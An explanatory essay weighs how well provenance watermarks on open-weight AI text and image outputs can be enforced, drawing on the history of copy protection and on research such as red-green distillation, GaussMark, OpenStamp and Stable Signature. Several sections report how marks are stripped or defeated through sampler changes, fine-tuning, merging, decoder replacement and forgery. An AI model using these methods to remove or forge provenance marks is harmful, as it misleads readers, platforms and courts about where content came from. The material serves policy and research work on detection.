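# What the history of copy protection predicts about enforcing provenance on open-weight model outputs

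## Open-weight models, provenance marks and copy protection

A provenance mark is a machine-readable sign, in or attached to a piece of content, which shows that AI made it or which AI system did. Lawmakers want such marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video so that readers, platforms and courts can tell where an item came from. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add the mark before releasing the output. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whatever its licence says, so the person who downloads it controls the software that would add the mark. Film studios, record labels and game publishers had much the same difficulty, because their copy protection had to run on players and computers that their customers owned. The history of those schemes over several decades is some of the best available evidence on how marking rules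 for open-weight output are likely to fare.

### What a release contains

A developer who releases a model's weights publishes a set of very large files of numbers. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm's guide for corporate clients, describes them as "the numerical settings a model learns during training" and says they need a separate software platform to run. The weights often come under a custom licence written by the developer, with its own terms on commercial use, redistribution and attribution. The developer does not publish most of what went into the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source.

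Open-weight model files vary widely in size. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main public library of models. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Quantization, which stores each number less precisely, reduces that to about 1.4 terabytes, still far too large for a single consumer machine. The smallest open-weight models have fewer than one billion parameters, according to Gillin (2026) in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, and would fit on a phone at two bytes per parameter.

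Because open-weight models vary so much in size, "whoever runs the model" can mean a hobbyist with a laptop or a company with a server hall. Many users of the largest models rent access from a host instead of downloading anything. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to such hosts, chooses among more than 80 of them, according to *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026).

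An open-weight release is also permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the earlier version for every user. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over three million times a month, because it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. A developer who left out a provenance mark, or included a weak one, could therefore correct the mistake only in later releases.

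### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The software that runs the model uses the weights and the text so far to calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token's probability is *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all tokens. A short program called the sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, then the process repeats. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" may have a probability of 0.97, so the sampler almost always picks it. After "My favourite colour is", half a dozen tokens have a fair chance. The weights determine the probabilities, but the sampler that picks the token is ordinary code outside the weights.

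### How capable open-weight models are, and how widely used

By late 2026 open-weight models were too capable and too common for a marking regime to ignore. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each leading open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A proprietary model had first reached 337 points 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research organisation Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Both comparisons leave out models that laboratories have not released, so the true gap may be greater.

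Even if every proprietary model marked its output perfectly, anyone who wanted unmarked output of the same quality could get it from a downloadable model after about three to six months, if the recent lag holds.

Usage is harder to measure. Gillin reports that the open-weight share of tokens at Vercel, whose gateway passes customers' requests to many different models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. At the data company Databricks, the share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, as Blake reported in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026). Databricks's July figure is far below Vercel's August figure, probably because the two companies count different customers. Databricks uses anonymized traffic from thousands of enterprises on its gateway, and neither company can see requests that go straight to a model's developer. In *How big is the open model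 economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". It is clear enough that the open-weight share is rising, but not how large it is. Gateway data also exclude models that people run on their own machines, where marking rules would be hardest to enforce.

### Three ways to record origin

**Signed metadata** is a record of origin attached to a file and protected by a digital signature. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the record and the file's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if either the record or the contents have changed. A signed record is strong evidence of origin, but a missing record is no evidence, since the file may have lost its metadata or never had any. Pasted text carries no metadata. The developer of an open-weight model cannot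 safely ship its private key with the model, because anyone who has the key can sign anything in the developer's name. The person running the model therefore has to sign the output with their own key or leave it unsigned.

**Watermarks** are embedded in the content itself, so they can survive copying that strips metadata. In text, a watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice, too slight for a reader to notice but measurable by a detector designed to find it. In an image, it is a pattern in the picture. Detecting a watermark is less certain than checking a signature, because the detector returns a probability rather than a yes or no.

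With **provider-side logs**, the company that runs a model records its outputs without altering them, and an investigator can ask the company to search the record for a suspicious passage. This works for a hosted service because every request passes through the provider. Casper and colleagues note that the developer of a closed model can know its customers, watch for misuse and enforce its terms, whereas nobody can centrally monitor an open-weight model. Each host of an open-weight model could keep a log, but an investigator would then have to ask dozens of companies, and a person running a private copy is unlikely to keep one. Cooley notes that a company that hosts its own model also takes on the monitoring and safeguards.

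### Why a generation-time mark needs the operator's consent

Developers usually watermark text by altering the sampler, the software that selects each token of a model's output. The result is a generation-time watermark, a hidden statistical signal created, for instance, by slightly favouring some tokens over others. A company that serves a closed model runs the sampler itself, and its customers cannot change it. When the same company releases weights, it can recommend or supply a sampler that adds a watermark, but the operator decides which sampler to run. Casper and colleagues state that users can disable watermarks of this kind. A host with no hostile intent may also omit the watermark because it already has fast sampling code and never installs the developer's version.

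This is why researchers turned to weight-embedded watermarks, which they build into the model's parameters so that ordinary use produces marked output. The signal should remain even if the operator changes the sampler, because it lies in the model's output probabilities. Casper and colleagues write that marks harder to tamper with have to be "baked into" the weights.

The operator also holds the weights, however, and people often change weights for reasons unrelated to provenance. They fine-tune a model by training it further on their own material, or merge several models by combining their weights into one. They also quantize models to save memory, which reduces Kimi K3.1 Pro from 5.6 terabytes to 1.4. Evaluations cited by Casper and colleagues suggest that current content watermarks can become undetectable after each of these steps. The word "robust" often covers two properties, and a watermark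 may do well on one and badly on the other. Here, *durability* is how well a weight-embedded watermark survives changes to the model, and *robustness* is how well a watermark survives changes to the content, such as editing or compression.

Some related techniques serve other purposes. Heritage inference compares the weights of two models to see whether one descends from the other. This helps a developer who suspects a licence breach but does little for a reader who doubts a photograph. Hardware locking ties a model to certified secure chips, an idea with precedents in ordinary software. Casper and colleagues expect it to be useful only in niche applications. They add that a locked model is no longer open-weight in the usual sense, because its users cannot run it independently.

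Developers have so far written little about model provenance techniques. The same team read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and for six image and video generators, most of them prominent in deepfake research. None of the reports mentioned such techniques. The team warns that developers may have used techniques they didn't report. Even so, an unannounced mark is of little use to an outsider who wants to check for it.

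### Detection rates and false positives

Claims about watermarks usually rest on the *detection rate*, the share of marked items that a detector finds, and the *false-positive rate*, the share of unmarked items that it flags by mistake. The detector gives each item a score and flags those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate, which is often 1%.

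An examination board might check 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 carry a watermark, using a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector would flag 900 of the marked essays and 90 of the 9,000 others, so one accusation in eleven would be wrong. If only 100 essays carried the mark, it would flag 90 of them and 99 unmarked essays. Most accusations would then be wrong, so the detector needs a much stricter threshold when marks are rare.

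Open weights also make detection rates misleading. Say that students wrote 1,000 of the essays with AI, but half of those students used a model that applies no mark. The detector finds 450 of the 500 marked essays, which is a 90% detection rate but only about 45% of the AI-written work. A watermark's published detection rate covers only marked items, so it stays the same however many people use unmarked models.

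### The vocabulary of copy protection

Digital rights management, or DRM, is technology that restricts how a buyer can copy or use a digital work. DVD encryption, for example, allowed only licensed players to show the film. A region lock stops a device from playing works sold for another part of the world. A forensic mark is a hidden mark that lets an investigator trace a copy to its source, such as the one person who received that copy of an unreleased film, but it doesn't restrict copying or use. DRM usually has the backing of an anti-circumvention law, which bans bypassing a technical protection or supplying tools for doing so.

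Forensic marks are the closest match to AI watermarks, since both leave the content fully usable and work only when someone checks for them. DRM has a different aim, but it shares a weakness with generation-time watermarks because both depend on a device or program that someone else controls.

### Four questions for every case

Enforcing a mark depends partly on who controls the device or software that must apply or obey it. Customers own both sealed players and personal computers, but the maker of a player decides what software it runs, while the owner of a computer can usually choose. An open-weight model on a private machine is more like the computer. When a commercial host runs the same model, it is controlled by a company that can be identified and located.

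Control matters less if the person who has it wants the mark, so it also matters who benefits from the mark. A buyer of music gets nothing from a lock on the file, but a studio that sends out early copies of a film gains a good deal from marking each one, and it does the marking itself. With AI output, readers and platforms get most of the benefit, and the operator who would have to apply the mark may see it only as a burden unless customers or regulators demand it.

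The number of failures needed to defeat copy protection depends on whether the copies share a secret. If they do, one disclosure removes the protection from all of them, whereas if each copy has its own mark, losing one leaves the rest intact. Watermarking with open-weight models can fail in both ways. If editing removes the watermark from an essay, only that essay is affected. But once someone publishes a version of a capable model that doesn't watermark its outputs, anyone who wants it can use it, and nobody can recall it.

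Copy protection was backed by anti-circumvention law and, in some cases, by licences that manufacturers could not do without. Provenance marking is beginning to gain legal backing, including a duty in the European Union's AI Act, and open-weight models pass through a few intermediaries where a rule could be enforced. Hanouti and colleagues say that every major open-weight release already appears on Hugging Face, whose own service now sends its language-model requests through OpenRouter. But Hugging Face hosts more than three million models by Gillin's count, and Casper and colleagues observe that such platforms already struggle to identify and remove models that break their existing rules.

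## Watermarks written into the weights of text models

Much of the research on weight-embedded watermarks for text builds on the red-green scheme, a generation-time watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. The scheme works through the sampler, so later researchers looked for ways to make the weights produce a similar statistical pattern under any ordinary sampler.

### The red-green scheme

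Before choosing each token, the sampler feeds the previous token and a secret key into a function that splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The split looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it. The green list holds a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, often a quarter. The sampler then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token. A δ of 2 multiplies the probability of each green token relative to any red one by *e*², or about 7.4. If the green tokens together had a 25% chance of being chosen, they now have about a 71% chance.

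The boost has less effect when the model has little choice. For example, "Paris" might have a probability of 0.97 after "The capital of France is". If it falls on the red list and a quarter of the remaining probability is green, a δ of 2 lowers its probability only to about 0.93. Factual answers, computer code and worked mathematics contain many words or symbols that are nearly certain in this way, so they carry a weaker signal than essays or stories. The weight-embedded watermarks described below share this weakness because they also work by shifting choices that the model leaves open.

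To check a passage, the detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It reconstructs the two lists at each position and counts the green tokens. In unmarked text, chance alone makes about a share γ of the tokens green. For a passage of *T* tokens with *G* green ones, the test statistic is

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*)

With a γ of 0.25, an unwatermarked passage of 200 tokens contains about 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A passage with 90 green tokens therefore has a *z*-score of about 6.5, which would occur by chance less than once in ten billion passages. For a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold is a *z*-score of about 2.33, or 65 green tokens. For a given proportion of green tokens, the *z*-score grows with the square root of the length, so a 50-token passage with the same proportion as 90 in 200 scores only about 3.3.

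*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains that the split can also depend on several preceding tokens, or on none. If it depends on none, the green list never changes, and an outsider who studies enough output may work out which tokens are on it. Using several tokens makes the lists vary more, but editing one word then also changes the lists for the tokens after it, which makes the watermark less robust.

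### Distillation

Gu and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to produce the pattern without the special sampler. Their method, watermark distillation, uses a "teacher" and a "student", both of which start as copies of Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. The teacher runs with the red-green sampler. Training then adjusts the student's weights until its plain next-token probabilities match the teacher's boosted ones. The quantity to minimise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

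Σ *p*(teacher) × log [*p*(teacher) / *p*(student)]

summed over the vocabulary and averaged over many positions in ordinary text. It equals zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. In another version of the method, the teacher writes 640,000 marked passages and the student trains on them as it would on any other text.

After 5,000 training steps, the student model produced watermarked text under a standard sampler. For the stronger watermark settings, the median passage had a *p*-value below 0.0001, meaning that unmarked text would score that high less than once in 10,000 times. The detector is the same as in the original scheme, so it still needs only the key and the text.

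The student learned weak watermarks less well. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRO*, measured this on Llama-3-8B using the AUC, the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. With a weak watermark (δ = 1), the teacher's text had an AUC of 0.99 and the student's had 0.84. Raising δ to 2 brought the student's AUC to 0.99, but the perplexity of its text rose from 4.1 to 5.0. Perplexity measures how poorly a separate reference model predicts a text, and a higher value usually means less fluent writing. When the lists depended on two preceding tokens, the student barely learned the pattern.

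A third party can also train its own model to reproduce another model's watermark. Gu and colleagues showed that damaging text can then appear to come from a developer who had nothing to do with it. They conclude that a watermark should be used only to identify text as machine-made, never to blame a particular model. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) consider such forgery less important for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads a marked model can already make it write harmful text with a genuine mark. In either case, a positive test is poor evidence of who was responsible for the text.

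### Keyed noise

Distillation takes thousands of training steps, but *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) requires no training. It adds small random numbers, which serve as the secret key, to the weights of a single layer. The change is too small to noticeably harm the model's writing, but it makes some texts slightly more probable and others slightly less.

The detector measures whether a passage is one of those that the change favours. It starts from the original, unmarked model and calculates the gradient, which lists how strongly the log-probability of the passage responds to a small change in each weight. For a small key ξ, the inner product of ξ with the gradient is roughly the amount by which the key raised the passage's log-probability. Dividing by the size of the gradient and by the standard deviation of the noise, σ, gives the score:

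ψ = ξ · ∇ log *p*(text) / (σ × ‖∇ log *p*(text)‖)

If a person or another AI model wrote the passage without the marked model, the text has no connection with the key, and ψ follows a standard normal distribution. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a 1% false-positive rate without any assumption about how people write. Block and colleagues stress that this guarantee matters in plagiarism disputes, where unreliable detectors have led schools to accuse students wrongly.

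This guarantee requires a more demanding detector, which needs the key, the original model and a gradient calculation for each passage. Checking a text therefore takes more computation than having the model read it. Screening millions of posts this way would be expensive for a platform, especially with a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The published algorithm also takes the user's prompt as an input, which an investigator seldom has. In *MarkTune*, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) ran the detector without the prompt and still found 71% of marked news passages from Llama-2-7B at a 1% false-positive rate. They then trained the marked model further, using the detector's score as a reward and penalizing poor text. This raised the detection rate to 98% with almost no change in perplexity.

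*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, by Christ, Gunn and colleagues, adds a fixed random number, called a bias, to the score that the model's last layer calculates for each token. Tokens with a positive bias appear slightly more often in the model's output. To test a passage, the detector adds up the biases of the distinct tokens in it. As in the red-green scheme, it needs only the key and the text. A second detector examines the weights of a suspect model, which is closer to proving ownership of a model than to marking its output.

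Christ and colleagues call their watermark "unremovable" and prove a theorem to support the claim. For a vocabulary of *n* tokens and noise of standard deviation ε, adding the watermark moves the biases a distance of about ε√*n*. Erasing it requires moving them at least on the order of ε*n*/√(log *n*), nearly √*n* times as far. The proof assumes that a model gets worse as its biases move away from the original ones, and under that assumption erasing the watermark would leave a bad model.

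The theorem assumes that the person altering the model would take the marked biases as their best guess at the original ones, with normally distributed uncertainty around that guess. For detection from text, it also assumes that the person changes only the biases in the last layer, and that the text contains enough distinct tokens and enough open choices. Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout a model, so the theorem does not cover it. With an ε of 0.3, the guarantee becomes meaningful only above about 125 distinct tokens, but most of the responses in the experiments had fewer than 100. Prominent open-weight models also have no biases in the last layer, so a developer would have to change the architecture to add them. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that for this reason the watermark is not durable on current architectures.

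### An edited output layer

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, August 2026) combines context-dependent green lists with a direct edit to the weights. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*, and its output layer multiplies *h* by a matrix, *U*, to get the token scores. OpenStamp replaces *U* with *U* + Δ*W*, so the scores become *Uh* + Δ*Wh*, and the added term boosts the green tokens.

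The matrix Δ*W* combines three steps. It rearranges *h* so that passages with similar meanings lie close together, uses the result to select one of a fixed set of green lists, and boosts the tokens on that list. The watermark therefore tends to favour the same tokens for sentences that mean the same thing, which makes it more robust to rewording. After a language model paraphrased marked passages from Llama-2-7B, the detector still found 91% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 60% for distilled red-green and 55% for GaussMark.

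OpenStamp's detector compares how probable the text is under the marked and the original model:

score = average over tokens of log [*p*(marked) / *p*(original)]

Computing the score requires running the model on the text and having both versions of the output layer, but not the prompt. The distribution of scores for unmarked text varies with the source, so Bakshi and colleagues set the threshold using samples of human writing and acknowledge that their test has no formal guarantee on its false-positive rate. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of news articles might flag a different share of student essays or translated letters.

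The method works only for a model whose original output layer has never been public. The developer has to release *U* + Δ*W* and keep *U* secret, since anyone with both could subtract one from the other and recover the watermark's secret. Bakshi and colleagues state this limit. They have also published marked versions of four popular models, but these can only be demonstrations, because the originals are already public. GaussMark has a similar limit, since its key is also the difference between the marked and original weights. With any of these schemes, a user who wants unmarked text can use the original model if it is still available. Weight-embedded watermarks can therefore do little about models people have already downloaded.

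### Durability after ordinary changes

Gloaguen and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of whether weight-embedded watermarks remain detectable after people quantize, fine-tune or merge a released model. They marked Llama-2-7B with each available scheme, modified it in common ways, and had each version continue 100 news articles for 200 tokens. Some of their detection rates appear below, measured at a 5% false-positive rate, which is more lenient than the usual 1%.

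| Change to the marked model | Red-green, distilled | GaussMark | Christ and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 99% | 96% | 95% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |
| Full fine-tuning on general web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
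| Full fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |

Quantization did almost no damage to the watermark, because it is designed to keep the model's behaviour, including the watermark, as close as possible to the original. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed, also did little damage when the training data was mathematics.

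Full fine-tuning on general web text was far more damaging. Green tokens are not overrepresented in web text, so the model's bias toward them fades as it trains. After 2,500 steps, the detector caught between 22% and 29% of the marked passages, at a false positive rate of 5%. Each test used only 100 passages, so a result near 50% could be off by about ten points either way. Small differences between the schemes therefore mean little, but the fall from 99% to 22% is much too large to be sampling error.

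The models also kept writing well. Over 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate for the "unremovable" watermark fell from 98% to 23%, while the model's perplexity went from 7.5 to 7.0. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only changes to the last-layer biases, but it means that the predicted trade-off between removing the watermark and preserving quality does not extend to ordinary fine-tuning.

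The merging test was harsher than most real cases because it combined the marked model with its own unmarked original. People usually merge models that descend from the same release, which would all have started with the watermark. The mathematics results somewhat overstate how well the watermarks survive, because the test passages were news articles. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested mathematical text instead, they found a significantly weaker signal. A watermark fades fastest in text on the subject of the fine-tuning, which is also the subject people are most likely to use the resulting model for.

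A second experiment suggests that longer exposure helps. The same team distilled a red-green watermark into GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using either about 40 million or about nine billion tokens of training text. They also tested a model that had learned from the marked teacher from the start of its training. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate was 48% for the short distillation, 81% for the long one and 91% for the model that had learned the watermark from the start. After fine-tuning on general web text, the corresponding rates were 47%, 63% and 57%. Learning the watermark from the start therefore worked best against fine-tuning on a narrow subject, while long distillation held up slightly better against general text. Either method would be expensive for a large model, and both watermarks still weakened considerably after general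 fine-tuning.

### Methods designed for durability

Since then, several teams have trained watermarks for durability. PRO, the October 2025 method from Xue and colleagues, trains a small network alongside the language model to choose which tokens to boost, so that the watermark becomes a pattern the model can reproduce. The training also simulates weight changes that would weaken the watermark and penalises the model for being sensitive to them. Detection requires the small network and a separate language model that turns the preceding words into numbers, but not the marked model or the prompt.

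PRO does improve durability against fine-tuning, but only partly. On Llama-3-8B, 1,500 steps of mathematics training reduced its detection rate from 99% to 37% at a 5% false-positive rate, while distilled red-green fell from 96% to 23%. After training on computer code, the rates were similar, at 39% for PRO and 26% for distilled red-green. PRO's advantage was larger after an even merge, at 57% against 30%. Xue and colleagues emphasise that the AUC stayed above 0.80 after these changes, which sounds much better than a detection rate of 37%, but both figures describe the same test. An AUC of 0.81 means that marked texts usually score higher than unmarked ones, but at a threshold that wrongly flags one unmarked text in twenty, the detector still misses nearly two-thirds of the marked ones.

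These figures are also hard to compare across studies. Gloaguen and colleagues found that distilled red-green kept a 55% detection rate after 2,500 steps of mathematics training on Llama-2-7B, but in the PRO experiments it kept only 23% after 1,500 steps on Llama-3-8B. The base models and training settings differed, so a developer would need to repeat the test on a new model before relying on either number.

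*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, July 2026) bases its test cases on the ways people combine models in practice, and reports more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. The researchers first fine-tuned a watermarked version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into specialists in mathematics, German and French. Before any merging, fine-tuning alone reduced the average detection rate on a specialist's own subject from about 98% to between 15% and 25%, at a 1% false-positive rate. On other subjects it fell to between 28% and 40%.

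Their remedy, merge-adversarial training, adds a simulated merge to every step of the distillation. The program blends the current weights, θ, with those of the unmarked original, θ₀, in a random proportion α:

θ(merged) = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

It then measures how well the blended model reproduces the watermark and adjusts θ to improve the result. The student learns a watermark that still works when other weights dilute it. Before merging, the detection rate in English was 98.0%, compared with 98.7% for ordinary distillation. After merges by spherical interpolation, which blends two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line, the new method was ahead of ordinary distillation by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Training took about six hours on eight graphics processors, compared with four hours on four for ordinary distillation, which is little extra computation for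 a model of this size.

A merge of two specialists trained this way had a higher detection rate than either specialist alone, so merging recovered some of the signal lost in fine-tuning. But the method does not prevent that loss, and the signal is not recovered if a user fine-tunes a model without merging it afterwards. GaussMark, which is not a distilled watermark, also became harder to detect after modification. Its detection rate fell from about 89% to about 34% after an even merge with the unmarked original.

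Strengthening the initial signal also leaves more of it after fine-tuning. The watermark that Zhao and colleagues trained with MarkTune faded about as fast as the others under low-rank fine-tuning on web text, but it started with a higher detection rate and was still clearly detectable after 1,500 steps. OpenStamp also faded in a similar test, though less than GaussMark, distilled red-green or Christ and colleagues' scheme.

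Bakshi and colleagues also tested instruction tuning, which turns a model that only continues text into one that answers requests. It is one of the most common changes people make to a newly released base model. They tuned watermarked versions of Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and measured detection at a 1% false-positive rate on two kinds of output.

| Watermark after instruction tuning | Continuing news articles | Answering instructions |
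|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |
| Christ and colleagues | 97% | 71% |
| GaussMark | 78% | 30% |
| Red-green, distilled | 95% | 9% |

Instruction tuning weakened all four watermarks on answers to instructions, which are what most users of such a model want, but it barely affected three of them on news articles. The figures are averages over three runs, and the results behind the 9% for distilled red-green varied widely, so the true average could be somewhat higher or lower. OpenStamp's 70% improves on most earlier results, but a developer can obtain it only by keeping the original output layer secret from the start.

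All these durability experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has several hundred times as many. Larger models might retain a watermark better or worse, and the published results give little basis for predicting which.

### Detection rates as evidence

A lower detection rate makes a positive result less reliable, even when the false-positive rate stays at 1%. Suppose an investigator has 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 come from an instruction-tuned copy of a marked model. With a detection rate of 70%, like OpenStamp's, the detector finds about 700 of them and wrongly flags about 90 of the other 9,000, so nearly nine in ten positive results are correct. With a rate of 9%, like distilled red-green's, it finds about 90 and wrongly flags about 90, so only about half are correct.

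A positive result multiplies the odds that a text came from the marked model by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. In this collection, those odds are 1 to 9 before the test. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a detection rate of 70% multiplies them by 70, to nearly 8 to 1, and a detection rate of 9% multiplies them by 9, to even odds. A stricter threshold would reduce false positives, but it would also lower a detection rate that is already poor.

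Negative results also become less informative as the detection rate falls. At a 70% detection rate, about 3% of the texts that test negative come from the marked model. At a 9% detection rate, the share is just over 9%, close to the 10% in the whole collection, so a negative result gives the investigator almost no information.

Some of the research uses more lenient thresholds, which produce more false positives. After mathematics training, PRO's 37% detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate would yield about 370 true hits and 450 false ones in the same collection. That is more than the 230 true hits from distilled red-green, but most of PRO's hits would still be false.

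In practice the investigator will not know which version of the model produced a given text, or the detection rate for that version. If half of the 1,000 texts came from an unmodified copy with a 99% detection rate and half from a tuned copy with a 9% rate, the detector would find 495 of the 500 texts from the unmodified copy but only 45 of the 500 from the tuned one.

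## Watermarks in open image generators

An image has hundreds of thousands of pixels in which to hide a signal, so image watermarks can work at much lower false-positive rates than text watermarks. But they depend just as heavily on who controls the software. Open image generators were an early test of what happens when a developer leaves watermarking to the operator.

### The Stable Diffusion watermark

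When Stability AI and its research partners released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the public code added an invisible watermark in a separate step after the model had generated an image. The watermark therefore did not depend on the model's weights. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues pointed out in *The Stable Signature* (2023) that operators could easily skip that step.

Versions of open image generators without the watermark have spread. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested fifty image-generation systems, many of them built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, another developer of open-weight image models. Both companies use the same open-source watermarking library for some of their models. The study found its watermark in six systems whose operators had never announced one, presumably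 because they had left the developer's code unchanged. It found no watermark in many other systems built on the same models. Hugging Face's ready-made demonstration pages for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and XL also produced images with no detectable mark.

Some people disliked the watermark for reasons unrelated to deception. In a Hugging Face thread, *StableDiffusionXLPipeline's watermark introduces undesirable pixel noises in generated images*, users complained that the default watermark left visible dots in their pictures. A few complaints are little evidence of how common the problem was, but operators who saw the dots had no reason to keep a watermark that degraded their images.

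The watermark was also fragile where operators did apply it. Fernandez and colleagues tested their own implementation of the technique and recovered 86% of the hidden bits from untouched images, but only 51% or 52% after a crop or a change in brightness. Guessing would give 50%.

### Stable Signature

Stable Diffusion works in two stages. A diffusion model turns random noise, step by step, into a compact grid of numbers called a latent, and a second network, the decoder, turns the latent into pixels. Fernandez and colleagues, most of them at Meta, put the watermark into the decoder's weights, so the operator doesn't need to run a separate marking step.

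They first train two small networks together. One hides a string of 48 bits in an image, and the other, the extractor, reads the string back after crops, compression and similar edits. They then discard the first network, choose a fixed 48-bit signature and adjust the decoder until the extractor reads that signature in every image it produces. The adjustment minimises

*L* = *L*(message) + λ × *L*(image)

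The first term measures errors in the extracted bits, and the second measures the visible difference from the picture the original decoder would have made. A larger λ gives better pictures but a weaker watermark. At the default λ of 2, the adjustment uses fewer than 500 images and takes about a minute on one graphics processor, a tiny fraction of what training the model requires.

To test an image, the detector counts how many of the 48 extracted bits match the signature. An unmarked image should match about 24 by chance, like 48 tosses of a coin. The false-positive rate for a threshold of τ matches is therefore

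FPR = Σ C(48, *k*) / 2⁴⁸, summed from *k* = τ to 48

where C(48, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 48. A threshold of 33 matches keeps the rate below 1%, 41 keeps it below one in a million, and 44 below one in a billion. The formula holds only if the bits from unmarked images really do behave like independent coin tosses, so Fernandez and colleagues corrected the extractor's output to make them do so.

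Platforms need thresholds this strict. A site that receives a billion images a day would wrongly flag around ten million of them at a 1% false-positive rate, but only about a thousand at a rate of one in a million.

In the 2023 experiments, the detector found 99% of unedited images at a false-positive rate of one in a billion. It found 84% after a crop that kept a tenth of the picture, and 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression. The team measured these detection rates but calculated the false-positive rate from the formula, because such rare errors would hardly ever appear in a test. They used one of Meta's internal models, not Stable Diffusion.

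*SleeperMark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) later reported less favourable results for Stable Signature in a comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the watermark's detection rate was 99.8% for unedited images, but it averaged 72% across eight common edits and was 29% after resizing.

The method can also serve as a forensic mark if the developer gives each customer a decoder with its own signature. In the original experiments, the extractor picked out the right customer from 100,000 for 98% of unedited images. With a public release, everyone downloads the same file, so the signature can identify the model but not the person who used it.

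### Fine-tuning an image model

People customise image models even more casually than language models, often to add a drawing style or a particular face. Meta's announcement, *Stable Signature* (2023), argues that the watermark survives this because the popular techniques change the diffusion model but not the decoder, which carries the watermark. The language models in the previous section have no such separate component to hold a watermark.

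The protection lasts only as long as the decoder stays the same. Wang and colleagues found Stable Signature's mark highly vulnerable when the decoder was retrained or replaced. Marking a decoder also achieves little if an unmarked one that fits the same model is already public. OpenStamp has the same limitation with text.

Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, compared the two possible homes for the mark. Their method, DistSeal, begins with a network *W* that adds a 64-bit message *m* to a latent *z*:

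*z*(marked) = *z* + ε*W*(*z*, *m*)

where ε sets the strength. They then either continue training the diffusion model on marked latents, or train the decoder to produce marked pictures from ordinary ones. Averaged over a range of edits, the extractor read 94.8% of the bits correctly with the mark in the diffusion model and 96.8% with the mark in the decoder. The decoder version was also more robust than one trained by Stable Signature's recipe on the same underlying watermark. After compression, cropping and darkening together, it kept 91% of the bits, against 78%.

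Fine-tuning showed a clearer difference between the two locations, because it weakened the mark in the diffusion model but would not have affected one in the decoder. Rebuffi and colleagues gave the marked diffusion model 2,500 steps of low-rank fine-tuning on fifty unmarked pictures of one subject. The extractor then read 82% of the bits after gentle training and 70% after more aggressive training. If the bits read from unmarked images match only by chance, a 64-bit message needs 51 matches, or 80%, for a false-positive rate of one in a million. A typical image would therefore just pass after gentle training and fail after aggressive training, although even the latter would pass at a 1% false-positive rate. For a second generator, which builds images from tokens much as a language model builds text, the figures fell to 76% and 65%.

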